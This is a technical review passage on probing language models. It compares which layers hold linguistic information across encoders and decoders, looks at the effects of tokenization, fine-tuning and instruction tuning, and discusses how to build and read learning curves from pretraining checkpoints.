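The five encoders in *Where meaning lives* all have 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and at most 570 million parameters. Its five decoders have 24 to 64 layers, vectors of 2,880 to 5,376 numbers and at least 14 billion parameters. If the two groups have different layer patterns, the cause could be the direction of attention, the size of the model or the training data. No choice of scale can separate these causes, because all three differ between the groups.

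### BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA

Fayyaz and colleagues controlled for depth and width by comparing the base versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, which all have 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors. The models differ mainly in their training objectives. BERT and XLNet both learn to predict tokens, but XLNet predicts them in varying orders and omits BERT's second task of matching text segments.

ELECTRA trains a small generator network to fill in masked tokens, as BERT does, and a second network, the discriminator, to classify every token as original or replaced. If "landed" is masked in "the pilot landed the plane", the generator might fill in "painted", which the discriminator should mark as replaced.

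The researchers trained a separate probe on each layer and scored it by compression, measured with the online code. They used dependencies from the English Web Treebank, relations from a SemEval dataset, and entity types, semantic roles and coreference from OntoNotes. For an overall comparison, they also trained probes on a learned mixture of all layers and scored these by F1.

| Task | F1, all layers: BERT | F1: XLNet | F1: ELECTRA | Best compression: BERT | Compression: XLNet | Compression: ELECTRA |
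|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 94.18 | 93.93 | 94.77 | 15.25 | 14.13 | 16.15 |
| Entity types | 95.61 | 95.51 | 96.07 | 16.87 | 15.46 | 16.88 |
| Semantic roles | 90.91 | 90.56 | 91.69 | 13.94 | 13.32 | 14.44 |
| Coreference | 91.17 | 91.34 | 92.94 | 4.58 | 3.97 | 5.88 |
| Relations | 80.63 | 82.07 | 82.41 | 3.04 | 2.97 | 3.37 |

ELECTRA has the highest value in every row, although its lead over BERT in compression for entity types is only 0.01. On coreference and relations, XLNet has a higher F1 than BERT but lower compression. The F1 scores come from all layers together and the compression scores from the single best layer, so XLNet may do better on F1 because its layers complement one another.

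Fayyaz and colleagues located the information by averaging the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its compression score. The averages below are calculated from the scores they list for each layer.

| Task | Best layer: BERT | Best layer: XLNet | Best layer: ELECTRA | Average layer: BERT | Average: XLNet | Average: ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6.52 | 6.11 | 6.70 |
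| Entity types | 9 | 4 | 6 | 6.55 | 6.02 | 6.36 |
| Semantic roles | 7 | 4 | 7 | 6.32 | 5.98 | 6.36 |
| Coreference | 9 | 9 | 10 | 6.53 | 6.14 | 6.82 |
| Relations | 9 | 10 | 8 | 6.62 | 6.42 | 6.65 |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that linguistic information is in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later layers in ELECTRA. The averages support the conclusion about XLNet on all five tasks, but clearly support the one about ELECTRA only on dependencies and coreference. On semantic roles and relations, ELECTRA's average is at most 0.04 layers higher than BERT's, which is too little to interpret without repeated runs. On entity types, ELECTRA's average is lower than BERT's.

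The differences look small because averages of this kind stay close to the middle layer, here layer 6. The full curves show a clearer difference between XLNet and BERT. For dependencies, layer 3 of XLNet already reaches 93% of that model's best compression, compared with 70% for BERT and 68% for ELECTRA. By layer 12, XLNet has lost 49% of its best compression and BERT 27%. XLNet's average is low both because the information becomes readable sooner and because it fades more near the output.

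#### The explanation from training objectives

Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the training objective determines which layers hold linguistic information. To restore a token, the final layers of BERT and XLNet have to turn a contextual vector back into something close to a single word, and they may lose linguistic information in the process. ELECTRA is trained to detect replaced tokens, which requires judging whether a word fits its context, so keeping linguistic information up to the last layers would help.

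If this is right, compression should fall less near the output in ELECTRA than in BERT. The layer scores give a mixed answer:

| Task | Fall from best layer to layer 12: BERT | Fall: ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 27% | 16% |
| Semantic roles | 18% | 14% |
| Entity types | 7% | 16% |
| Coreference | 11% | 19% |
| Relations | 15% | 24% |

From its peak to layer 12, ELECTRA loses less compression than BERT on two tasks and more on three. At layer 12 it still has better compression than BERT on dependencies, semantic roles and coreference, but on coreference this is because its peak is much higher.

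The explanation also doesn't account well for the difference between XLNet and BERT, since both predict tokens. XLNet has a different architecture, based on Transformer-XL, and uses two streams of attention to predict tokens out of order. Any of these features could move the information to earlier layers. Isolating the effect of the training objective would require models with the same architecture, trained on the same text.

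### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

Li and Subramani ran the largest comparison that includes recent decoders, studying lexemes (dictionary entries) and inflection in models from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. For English, they probed 19 models on nouns, verbs and adjectives from the GUM corpus. If a tokenizer had split a word, they used the vector of its last piece.

The table shows how accurately linear probes identified the lexeme at each of five relative depths, and their lowest and highest accuracy for inflection across those depths.

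| Model | Lexeme, 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Inflection, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 | 93.4–97.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 91.4 | 80.5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 30.9 | 93.9–98.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 90.6 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 | 91.5–97.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 | 94.2–98.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 93.6–97.4 |
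| OLMo 2 7B | 83.2 | 88.3 | 75.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 | 89.7–97.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 91.2–97.6 |

Li and Subramani conclude that word identity becomes harder to read in deeper layers, while inflection stays readable in every layer. They suggest that models retain inflection because it limits which word forms can appear, and lose word identity as the vectors incorporate more context.

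Accuracy falls with depth much more in the encoders than in recent decoders. From the first to the last depth, it falls by 35 points in BERT-base and 60 in DeBERTa, but by 12 in Llama 3.1 and 7 in OLMo 2. In Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, accuracy drops toward the middle, partly recovers, and then falls again. Rizwan and colleagues found a similar pattern for token identity in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3.

Inflection accuracy also looks flat across layers because it starts high. An English word's ending often reveals its inflection, so in most models a probe at layer 0 is already right more than nine times in ten. Error counts show the differences between layers more clearly. In BERT-base, the probe makes 66 errors per 1,000 words at layer 0, 23 in the middle and 49 at the top. Context removes about two thirds of the errors, and the number then roughly doubles in the upper layers. Accuracy therefore rises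 and then falls, as it does for other syntactic probes of BERT.

The two tasks also differ in difficulty, as Li and Subramani acknowledge. There are far more lexemes than inflections, and the probes made most of their errors on rare words and rare forms. This difference in difficulty may explain some of the contrast between fading lexeme information and stable inflection information, because a small loss of information lowers accuracy more when a probe has to choose among many labels.

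#### Whether word identity becomes nonlinear

Li and Subramani also propose that word identity becomes harder for a linear probe to read, rather than simply disappearing. The BERT-base scores are consistent with this, as an MLP probe's lead over the linear probe grows from 5 points at layer 0 to 16 points at a relative depth of 75%.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP leads the linear probe by at most about 6 points at the five depths, and at the last layer it scores much lower, with 56.8% against the linear probe's 74.9%. At the last layer of GPT-2 small, the MLP identifies 7.5% of lexemes and the linear probe 53.0%. The MLP's scores are probably low mainly because it has only 64 hidden units to distinguish a large number of lexemes, while the linear probe can use every dimension of the vector. A small MLP can therefore be more restricted than a linear probe, so its score does not show how much nonlinear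 information a layer contains.

#### Larger models

Within a model family, linear probes identify lexemes better in larger models. At the last layer, accuracy rises from 53.0% in GPT-2 small to 60.9% in GPT-2 XL, and from 59.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 78.1% in Qwen2.5-7B. But accuracy on the control task, which uses arbitrary labels, rises by almost the same amount. Between the two Qwen models, it rises by 19.1 points, compared with 18.2 for lexemes.

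This has two possible explanations. Larger models may keep a clearer record of the word, which would help with both kinds of label, or their wider vectors may give the probe more weights to memorize with. The results for inflection change too little with model size to decide between them.

#### Attention outputs and the residual stream

Li and Subramani also probed the output of the attention heads separately from the residual stream. Lexeme accuracy in the middle layers was roughly 20% to 40% from attention outputs, compared with 60% to 90% from the residual stream. Inflection was easier to read from both, with accuracies of 70% to 100%, though accuracy was usually higher from the residual stream. These results fit the view that word identity persists in the residual stream from layer 0.

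#### The order of tasks in recent models

Lexemes and inflection are only two properties, and both are too close to layer 0 to test whether recent models follow the order Tenney and colleagues reported for BERT. An earlier version of the paper by Li and Subramani included eight more English tasks and reported that the order persists in models such as Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, with part of speech and dependencies in early layers, entities and semantic roles in middle layers, and coreference and relations in late layers. The version published in July 2026 covers only lexemes and inflection. Testing the claim about order would also require the controls for difficulty, context length and random seeds described in the previous section.

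### Languages and tokenizers

De Vries and colleagues found roughly the same order of tasks across layers in the Dutch model BERTje and in multilingual BERT, but the most informative layers were consistently earlier in multilingual BERT. They see this as a difference between the models themselves, since it did not depend on the task. The comparison included only one model of each kind, so it cannot show that multilingual training is the cause.

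In a wider comparison, Li and Subramani studied six languages. For each, they probed a Goldfish model (a small 12-layer decoder trained only on that language) and several multilingual models. The table compares the accuracy of linear probes for lexemes in the Goldfish models and in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Language | Goldfish, 0% | 25% | 100% | Qwen2.5-7B, 0% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.6 | 85.9 | 65.2 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 78.1 |
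| Chinese | 97.2 | 94.1 | 75.1 | 88.3 | 98.3 | 77.6 |
| French | 88.8 | 81.3 | 61.9 | 54.1 | 94.3 | 71.4 |
| German | 88.6 | 83.1 | 56.9 | 48.0 | 94.2 | 65.1 |
| Russian | 89.6 | 85.4 | 63.1 | 31.5 | 96.0 | 69.6 |

In the Goldfish models, probes identify words most accurately at layer 0, and accuracy declines in later layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy first rises, and the rise is very large in French, German and Russian. For Russian, a probe identifies fewer than a third of the lexemes at layer 0 and 96% of them a quarter of the way through the layers.

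This is probably because a multilingual tokenizer splits more words into pieces in these languages. The probe reads only the last piece of each word. At layer 0, that piece may be just an ending shared by hundreds of words, so the probe can identify the lexeme only after attention has added information from the earlier pieces. The inflection score in Qwen2.5-7B also rises over the same layers, but by less, going from 74.4% to 94.9% in German, even though endings usually carry the inflection.

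The main result, that word identity starts high and then fades, therefore describes whole words better than split ones. A researcher comparing languages could report separate results for words that the tokenizer keeps whole and words that it splits.

Lexeme accuracy fell most steeply in Turkish, from about 95% to 25% when averaged over the models for that language, while Russian and Chinese kept 60% to 80% in later layers. Turkish builds long words from many suffixes, so a corpus contains many rare forms, and Li and Subramani found that the Turkish probes were the most sensitive to word frequency. The six corpora also differ in their texts and lexemes, so the size of the drop cannot be used to compare directly how the models process the languages.

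### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a specific task can change which layers are most informative. Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA for five epochs on MNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, and then repeated their probes on the frozen results. The last layer changed most clearly:

| Compression at layer 12 | BERT, before → after | XLNet, before → after | ELECTRA, before → after |
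|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 11.06 → 9.76 | 7.26 → 3.08 | 13.62 → 11.98 |
| Entity types | 15.64 → 13.60 | 10.84 → 5.38 | 14.10 → 11.21 |
| Semantic roles | 11.46 → 10.58 | 8.40 → 4.60 | 12.47 → 11.32 |
| Coreference | 4.09 → 3.67 | 2.82 → 2.01 | 4.76 → 4.26 |

BERT and ELECTRA lose 8% to 20% of their compression at the last layer. XLNet loses 29% to 58%, which leaves it with less compression there than at layer 0 on all four tasks. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the losses to the final layers giving up general linguistic information for the new task.

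Lower layers change much less. At layer 4 of BERT, compression falls from 12.75 to 12.12 for dependencies and from 3.59 to 3.57 for coreference. Because compression falls most in the top layers, the average layer moves down, but only by 0.1 to 0.2 layers in BERT and ELECTRA and 0.1 to 0.3 in XLNet on these four tasks.

The average can fall because the last layers lose information, without the information moving to lower layers. When XLNet is fine-tuned on inference, the average for entity types falls from 6.02 to 5.78, but the best layer rises from 4 to 5 and compression at layer 7 improves from 14.29 to 15.61. Entity types become easier to read in the middle of the network, and the average falls only because the last few layers lose so much of this information.

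#### How much the representations change

A linguistic probe can only detect changes that affect its labels. To measure change more generally, Fayyaz and colleagues used representational similarity analysis. They represented each of 5,000 sentences by the average of its token vectors and computed how similar the sentences were to one another before and after fine-tuning. If the two sets of similarities correlate strongly, the layer still arranges the sentences in much the same way. Fine-tuning changed mainly the top layers of BERT and ELECTRA, but it changed XLNet drastically.

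They then trained a classifier for the inference task itself on each layer. Before fine-tuning, the most useful layers were fairly low in XLNet, in the middle in BERT and higher in ELECTRA, which matches the results of the linguistic probes. Fine-tuning greatly improved the upper half of XLNet and changed ELECTRA less. The results were similar for two other tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and classifying its sentiment.

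In XLNet, the layers that lost the most linguistic information became much better at the new task. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that these layers were open to change because they had contained relatively little linguistic information to begin with. Three models are too few to test this explanation, but the result suggests that a lower probing score does not necessarily mean damage. Fine-tuned XLNet outperformed fine-tuned BERT on the inference task, despite its much lower linguistic scores in the last layer.

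#### Instruction tuning

Recent models usually go through a different kind of further training, instruction tuning, which teaches them to respond to requests. Li and Subramani probed six models before and after instruction tuning. The table gives the results for linear probes at the last layer.

| Model | Lexeme, base → tuned | Inflection, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 72.8 → 75.2 | 94.8 → 96.0 |
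| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9 → 78.3 | 96.2 → 96.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 76.3 → 75.7 | 96.5 → 96.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 77.2 → 78.9 | 95.3 → 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59.9 → 65.4 | 93.0 → 91.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.1 → 78.1 | 95.8 → 95.7 |

Accuracy for lexemes rises in four pairs, and no change in the table exceeds 5.5 points. At the other depths, the differences are at most 4 points, and the largest is at layer 0 of Gemma 2. No context is involved at that layer, so differences of a few points are weak evidence that the model processes language differently.

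The contrast with XLNet plausibly arises because fine-tuning on MNLI replaces word prediction with a choice among three labels, so the last layers no longer need to specify a word. An instruction-tuned model still produces its answer one token at a time, so its last layers keep much the same function. However, the two studies differ in models, properties and scores, and word identity and inflection are easy to read from most layers anyway. Testing whether instruction tuning also leaves coreference or semantic roles in place would require the same paired comparison on those tasks.

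## Probing training checkpoints

Probing successive checkpoints gives a learning curve, which shows when information becomes readable during pretraining. Most published curves show part of speech and phrase structure becoming readable early. Results on semantic tasks seem to conflict, but the studies use different tasks and measure training in different units.

### The procedure

The work has five steps:

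1. Obtain the checkpoints. Pythia, OLMo (another family of open models) and the MultiBERTs (copies of BERT-base trained from different random seeds) all come with them. For other models, the researcher has to run the pretraining and save copies.
2. Select checkpoints that lie close together early in training and further apart later.
3. Train a new probe on each checkpoint, with the same labelled data, settings and seeds every time.
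4. Train the same probe on the untrained model, at step 0.
5. Plot the scores against the number of tokens processed, usually on a logarithmic scale.

*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) shows why early checkpoints matter. The MultiBERTs were trained for two million steps, and the first official checkpoint with any training is at step 20,000. By then, scores on many linguistic tasks were already close to their final values. The researchers repeated the start of training for five seeds and saved 29 extra checkpoints up to step 20,000. The steepest gains came between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The original training text was not public, so they used a similar corpus, continued to step 40,000 and confirmed that the new curves lined up with the official ones.

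Pythia's checkpoints cover this period well, but a researcher can still miss it by sampling them too far apart. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) takes a checkpoint roughly every 20 billion tokens, which is about 9,500 steps in Pythia. At that spacing, which suits only skills that appear later, the first sample after step 0 would come after most of the gain on linguistic probes.

Probing the untrained model shows how much of a score requires no pretraining. In a pilot for *Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), MLP probes scored far higher than linear ones on an untrained RoBERTa. In some cases they scored almost as high as on any checkpoint, which would have made the learning curve nearly flat. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compare each checkpoint with the untrained model in the score itself, dividing the checkpoint's codelength by the codelength at step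 0.

A stricter baseline is a model trained on something other than language. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) found that most linguistic scores began to rise at the start of training but did not overtake a non-speech baseline until around 10,000 steps. The early rise is therefore weak evidence that the models had learned anything specific to speech.

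Training steps are a poor unit for comparing models. According to *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a step usually covers between 100,000 and 4 million tokens, so 10,000 steps can cover 1 billion to 40 billion tokens. Counting tokens removes this problem, but models at the same token count can still differ in size, training text and learning rate. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026), which follows the open models Pythia and Apertus, warns that the two models' checkpoints are not aligned in time and interprets each model's curve separately.

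### Why each checkpoint needs a new probe

Each checkpoint needs its own probe, because pretraining can change the direction in which a model represents a property without making the property any harder to read. Training one probe on the finished model and applying it to every checkpoint takes less compute, but it could miss a property that an earlier checkpoint represents in a different direction. Suppose each vector has two numbers. At one checkpoint, the first number is positive for nouns and negative for verbs, and the second is random. At the next checkpoint, the two numbers have switched roles. A probe trained at either checkpoint would classify every word correctly there but do no better than chance at the other.

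Real models change in a similar way. The weights of a linear probe give the directions that separate its labels, and principal subspace angles measure how far apart two sets of directions are, from 0° if they coincide to 90° if they are perpendicular. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared probes from consecutive checkpoints of small Pythia models. The angles grew until about step 1,000, stayed high until step 10,000, and then shrank to around 20° by the end of training, so the directions were still moving slightly after the probing scores had settled. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found angles above 80° between MultiBERTs with different seeds at the same step, so a probe from one training run cannot be reused on another either.

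The vectors themselves take even longer to settle. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, measured how similar the vectors of selected words were to their final versions. In Pythia, the similarity levelled off only after 100 billion tokens, a third of the way through training. They interpret this as the point where the model's semantics matures. However, the similarity would also fall if all the vectors rotated together, which would leave their meaning unchanged and not affect a newly trained probe.

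### How smoothing changes a curve

Probing scores fluctuate between checkpoints, so researchers often smooth their plots. Liu, Wang and colleagues plot an exponential moving average with a coefficient of 0.5, so each new point is the mean of the current score and the previous smoothed value. In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) average three consecutive scores. The invented scores below jump at the third checkpoint and drop briefly at the fifth.

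| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50 | 50 | 90 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| Moving average, coefficient 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 75 | 82.5 |
| Average with both neighbours | – | 63.3 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | – |

Both methods turn the jump into a gradual climb. The moving average shrinks the 20-point drop to 5 points. The three-point average removes the drop and makes the rise begin one checkpoint too early. Uneven checkpoint spacing adds to the distortion, since three neighbouring points may cover a few hundred steps at the start of training and 40,000 steps later. A plot should therefore also show the raw scores, and any claim about when a change happened should be based on them.

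### RoBERTa over a million updates

Liu, Wang and colleagues ran the broadest of the early studies. They reproduced the pretraining of RoBERTa-base on 205 gigabytes of news, web text, books, stories and Wikipedia. The model had 125 million parameters and trained for one million updates, each on a batch of 256 sequences. They saved about 62 checkpoints, one every 20,000 updates and more frequent ones during the first 12,800 updates.

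They tested every checkpoint with five test suites. Only the first suite trains a probe, which is a linear classifier on a learned mixture of all layers. The paper calls this structural probing, a term it uses for any trained classifier, not for the parse-tree probe of Hewitt and Manning. The other four suites use the model's own word predictions.

| Suite | What it tests | Example | Updates needed for 97% of the best score |
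|---|---|---|---|
| LKT | Linguistic labels | Part of speech, named entities, dependencies | 20% of the run |
| BLiMP | Grammar | Preferring "broke the unicycle" to "broken the unicycle" | 36% |
| LAMA | Facts and some common sense | Filling in what one can use to bathe a dog | More than half, on most tests |
| CAT | Common sense | Preferring the claim that money buys cars to the claim that it buys stars | More than half, on most tests |
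| oLMpics | Reasoning | Choosing how often a chicken has horns | Many tests never learned |

The last column uses a measure called learning progress. If s(t) is the score after t updates, then

LP(x) = the smallest t for which s(t) ≥ (x / 100) · max s,

where max s is the best score at any checkpoint. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate it for 90%, 95% and 97%, using the unsmoothed scores.

They report that 97% of the improvement on the structural linguistic probes came within the first 20% of updates. However, they define the threshold as 97% of the best score, which is easier to reach when the untrained model already scores well. Suppose two tasks both peak at 95%, so the threshold is 92.15%. If the untrained model scores 45% on one task and 85% on the other, reaching the threshold takes 94% of the total gain on the first task but only 72% on the second. To compare tasks, a researcher can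 instead set the threshold as a share of the gain over step 0.

The measure also doesn't work when a score falls. On the oLMpics test about how often something is true, the untrained model had the best score, so learning progress is zero updates even though the model never acquired the skill. On another test, about negated antonyms, a single number cannot describe the curve, because the score rose quickly, fell for much of the first half of training and rose again near the end.

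Facts and common sense came later than linguistic labels, but the tests also differ in method. A trained classifier can pick up a weak signal in the vectors, whereas a LAMA question counts as correct only if the model ranks the right word above every other word in its vocabulary. BLiMP tests grammar without training a classifier, and its scores still reached the threshold before those on most of the factual and commonsense tests, so the difference in method does not explain the whole delay. Progress was also uneven within the suites. Scores on factual questions derived from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, rose slowly and steadily, while scores on the Winograd test of pronouns fluctuated.

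#### Less than one pass through the data

One pretraining epoch took 360,851 updates, so the whole run covered 2.8 epochs. The first 20% of the run, or 200,000 updates, comes to

200,000 / 360,851 ≈ 0.55 epochs.

At 256 sequences of 512 tokens per update, this is about 26 billion tokens. The linguistic probes therefore came close to their best scores before the model was 60% of the way through its first pass over the corpus. Repeated text cannot explain their early rise, because all the text up to that point was new, apart from any duplicates in the corpus.

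### Whether semantic information comes later

Chiang and colleagues trained ALBERT, a version of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer and has only 12 million parameters. Its small size made it practical to store 1,000 checkpoints. They trained linear probes on layer 8 for part of speech, constituents, semantic roles and coreference, and all four scores rose together. The two syntactic scores rose quickly for 100,000 steps and then stopped improving. The semantic role score peaked around 150,000 steps and then declined slightly. The researchers conclude that the model acquires syntactic and semantic knowledge at the same time.

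*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* reached a different conclusion with a RoBERTa model trained on WikiText-103, about 103 million words of Wikipedia articles. Probing scores for part of speech, constituents and parse-tree distances came close to their best after 30 to 60 epochs, while scores for named entities and semantic roles kept improving. The paper compares this to the order of tasks that Tenney and colleagues found across BERT's layers.

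These results look very far apart when measured in epochs. The table converts the point at which syntactic scores levelled off (or, in the first row, reached the 97% threshold) into other units. The ALBERT figures assume 512 tokens per sequence and the same number of tokens per gigabyte as the larger RoBERTa corpus.

| Model | Corpus | Steps or epochs reported | Share of the run | Passes through the corpus | Text processed |
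|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, Liu, Wang and colleagues | 205 GB | 200,000 steps | 20% | 0.55 | 26 billion tokens |
| ALBERT, Chiang and colleagues | 16 GB | 100,000 steps | 10% | About 7 | 26 billion tokens |
| RoBERTa, *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* | 103 million words | 30–60 epochs | 7–13% of the way to the best checkpoint | 30–60 | 3–6 billion words |

The three studies differ by a factor of up to about 100 in the number of passes but by a factor of less than 10 in the amount of text processed, and in all three the syntactic scores level off within the first fifth of the run. They therefore agree fairly well about syntax. Liu, Wang and colleagues say little about semantics because the linguistic tasks they highlight are mostly syntactic and do not include semantic roles or coreference.

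The other two studies describe different parts of the curve. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed nine tasks at 58 checkpoints for each of five seeds, which is enough to show both parts. Every task except question answering, which stayed near chance, rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. On an axis that runs to a million steps, that period takes up less than 1% of the width, so the tasks appear to rise together, as Chiang and colleagues report. After that the curves separate:

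| Task | Later course in the MultiBERTs |
|---|---|
| Part of speech, topic of the text | Above 90% of the final score by about step 10,000 |
| Dependencies, coreference | Slow gains until about step 100,000 |
| Named entities | Still improving after step 100,000 |
| Sentiment, natural language inference | A second, small rise after step 100,000 |

This fits the claim that some semantic tasks keep improving for longer, but syntactic properties do not all emerge before semantic ones. Topic is among the earliest properties to emerge, and dependencies take about as long as coreference.

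A task can also look slower than another because its score has more room to improve. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* plots how many points each score is below that of the best checkpoint. Suppose one task gains 5 points over pretraining and another gains 30. When both have made 90% of their gain, the first is 0.5 points below its best score and the second is 3 points below, so the second looks slower even though both have progressed at the same pace. Part of speech starts with a high score and has little room to improve, so this effect probably accounts for some of its apparent speed.

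The two studies clearly conflict only on semantic roles, where the probe score declined in ALBERT but kept rising in the WikiText model. The ALBERT score comes from a single layer, and Chiang and colleagues suggest that particular layers lose some of this information as the model gets better at its training task. If so, the information could still be readable in another layer. ALBERT's shared weights cannot fully explain the decline, because the same probes also levelled off or fell slightly in the BERT and ELECTRA models that Chiang and colleagues trained. The two studies used different models, corpora and probes, so neither result refutes the other.

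Chiang and colleagues also tested factual knowledge, and found that ALBERT learned some facts and later lost them. It correctly completed a sentence about what Hamburg airport is named after at 200,000 steps, but not at 100,000, 500,000 or one million. They conclude that world knowledge does not generally improve as pretraining goes on. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of questions. Chiang and colleagues used part of a set called T-REx, on which RoBERTa's scores also levelled off quickly, while its scores on other factual questions kept rising.

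### Training time and the amount of text

A later checkpoint has had more updates, and during the first epoch it has also processed more distinct text. A learning curve cannot show which of the two caused an improvement. The two quantities are linked by

tokens processed = distinct tokens × number of passes,

so separating them requires several models that train for equally long on corpora of different sizes.

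Liu, Wang and colleagues compared training runs on 4 gigabytes of Wikipedia, 12 gigabytes of Wikipedia, and 36 gigabytes of Wikipedia, news and stories. Each run lasted a million updates, or roughly 140, 47 and 16 passes over the respective corpora. Tripling the amount of Wikipedia text made no substantial difference to the final scores. The mixed corpus led to faster learning and better results in every suite, which the researchers attribute to its variety. It is also the largest corpus, so size may have contributed, but size alone is a less likely explanation because tripling Wikipedia had little effect. With every corpus, the models learned linguistic labels before facts and common sense.

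Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021), in *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, tested a wider range of pretraining data sizes. They applied Hewitt and Manning's structural probe to the MiniBERTas, twelve RoBERTa models trained on 1 million to 1 billion words, with three models for each amount. The averages below are calculated from their scores for each model.

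| Pretraining text | Correct tree links, average | Range over three models | Main word of the sentence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 56.2% | 55.8–57.0% | 57.0% |
| 10 million | 61.2% | 60.1–62.0% | 69.4% |
| 100 million | 69.3% | 68.5–70.0% | 80.8% |
| 1 billion | 73.6% | 70.8–77.2% | 84.2% |

More text helps throughout, but each gain requires ten times as much. The three largest models also differ by 6.5 points among themselves, more than the 4.4 points between the averages for 100 million and 1 billion words. These three models were almost equally good at predicting words, so Pérez-Mayos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training settings. The first row is the hardest to compare with the others. Its models have 6 layers instead of 12, to limit overfitting, and the paper reports results for layer 7 of every model without explaining which layer that is in a six-layer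 model.

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) tested the same models with edge probing. As Liu, Wang and colleagues summarize it, about 10 million words were enough for 90% of the improvement on syntactic tasks. In the table above, going from 1 million to 10 million words brings only 29% of the gain between the smallest and largest amounts. The two percentages have different starting points, because the edge-probing study rescales each task so that 0 is the worst score of any model, usually an untrained one, and 1 is the best, usually that of the standard RoBERTa, trained on 30 billion words. Much of its 90% may therefore come from the first million words. Recovering a whole tree may also require more text than labelling spans.

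A model fully trained on 10 million words differs from a large model's checkpoint after its first 10 million words. In the run by Liu, Wang and colleagues, that checkpoint would come after roughly 100 updates, with the learning rate still at about 1% of its peak. The fully trained model's linguistic scores presumably depend on many passes over the same text. The result shows that a modest amount of distinct text can be enough to learn much of syntax, but not that a large model does so within its first 10 million words.

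### Pythia and OLMo

Most of the curves so far come from a single training run, and all come from masked language models or their relatives. Van der Wal and colleagues extended the evidence to decoders by training nine more copies of each Pythia model from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the originals, there are ten runs for each of five sizes. They probed the models on seven tasks, from part of speech to sentiment, using a learned mixture of layers.

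Scores began to improve around step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7% of pretraining) and rose rapidly until step 10,000 (21 billion tokens, or 7%). They then stayed stable on most tasks, except in the smallest models. The timing was similar across model sizes and seeds, which suggests that it does not depend on a single run. Larger models reached higher final scores, and models above 100 million parameters also had shorter codelengths relative to step 0 on semantic tasks. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in training loss and unusual benchmark scores, so repeated runs are still useful where available.

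Li and Subramani probed checkpoints of two larger decoders, Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 2 7B. Probes could already read inflection easily at the earliest checkpoints and improved only slightly after that. Their accuracy at identifying a word's lexeme was highest early on and tended to fall with further training, even as selectivity rose. Selectivity can rise because individual words become harder to recognize, as in ELMo's layer 2, so falling accuracy does not necessarily mean that the model is losing linguistic structure.

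*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found a related change in 1-billion-parameter Pythia and OLMo models without training probes on labels. It used crosscoders, which are networks that find features shared by several checkpoints or specific to one. Features that detect particular words became less important during training, while features for more abstract grammatical patterns emerged. Some simple features, such as line-break detectors, persisted.

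#### When syntax comes last

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports the reverse of the usual order. The study covers 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, one for every thousand steps up to step 36,000, or about 76 billion tokens. Each linear probe takes the average of a sentence's token vectors and predicts which of two versions the sentence is. The onset is the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reaches 70%. The second column shows how well a simple classifier does using only word counts.

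| What distinguishes the sentences | Word counts | Onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word, such as "betrayed" instead of "greeted" | 86% | Step 1,000 | 96.0% |
| A positive or negative adjective | 80% | Step 2,000 | 97.6% |
| A mild word that changes the morality of an act, such as lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" | 63% | Step 5,000 | 76.9% |
| A grammatical error, such as words in the wrong order | 59% | Step 6,000 | 77.4% |

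The onsets follow the order of the second column exactly, with probes succeeding earlier on tasks that can be solved more fully from individual words. This helps explain why part of speech appears so early in other studies, since most words have one usual tag. Part-of-speech curves are therefore too weak to support the broad conclusion that syntax is learned first. The order of the last two rows is uncertain, because the onset for mild words varied from step 4,000 to step 7,000 across four data splits, and the syntax probe used only one split.

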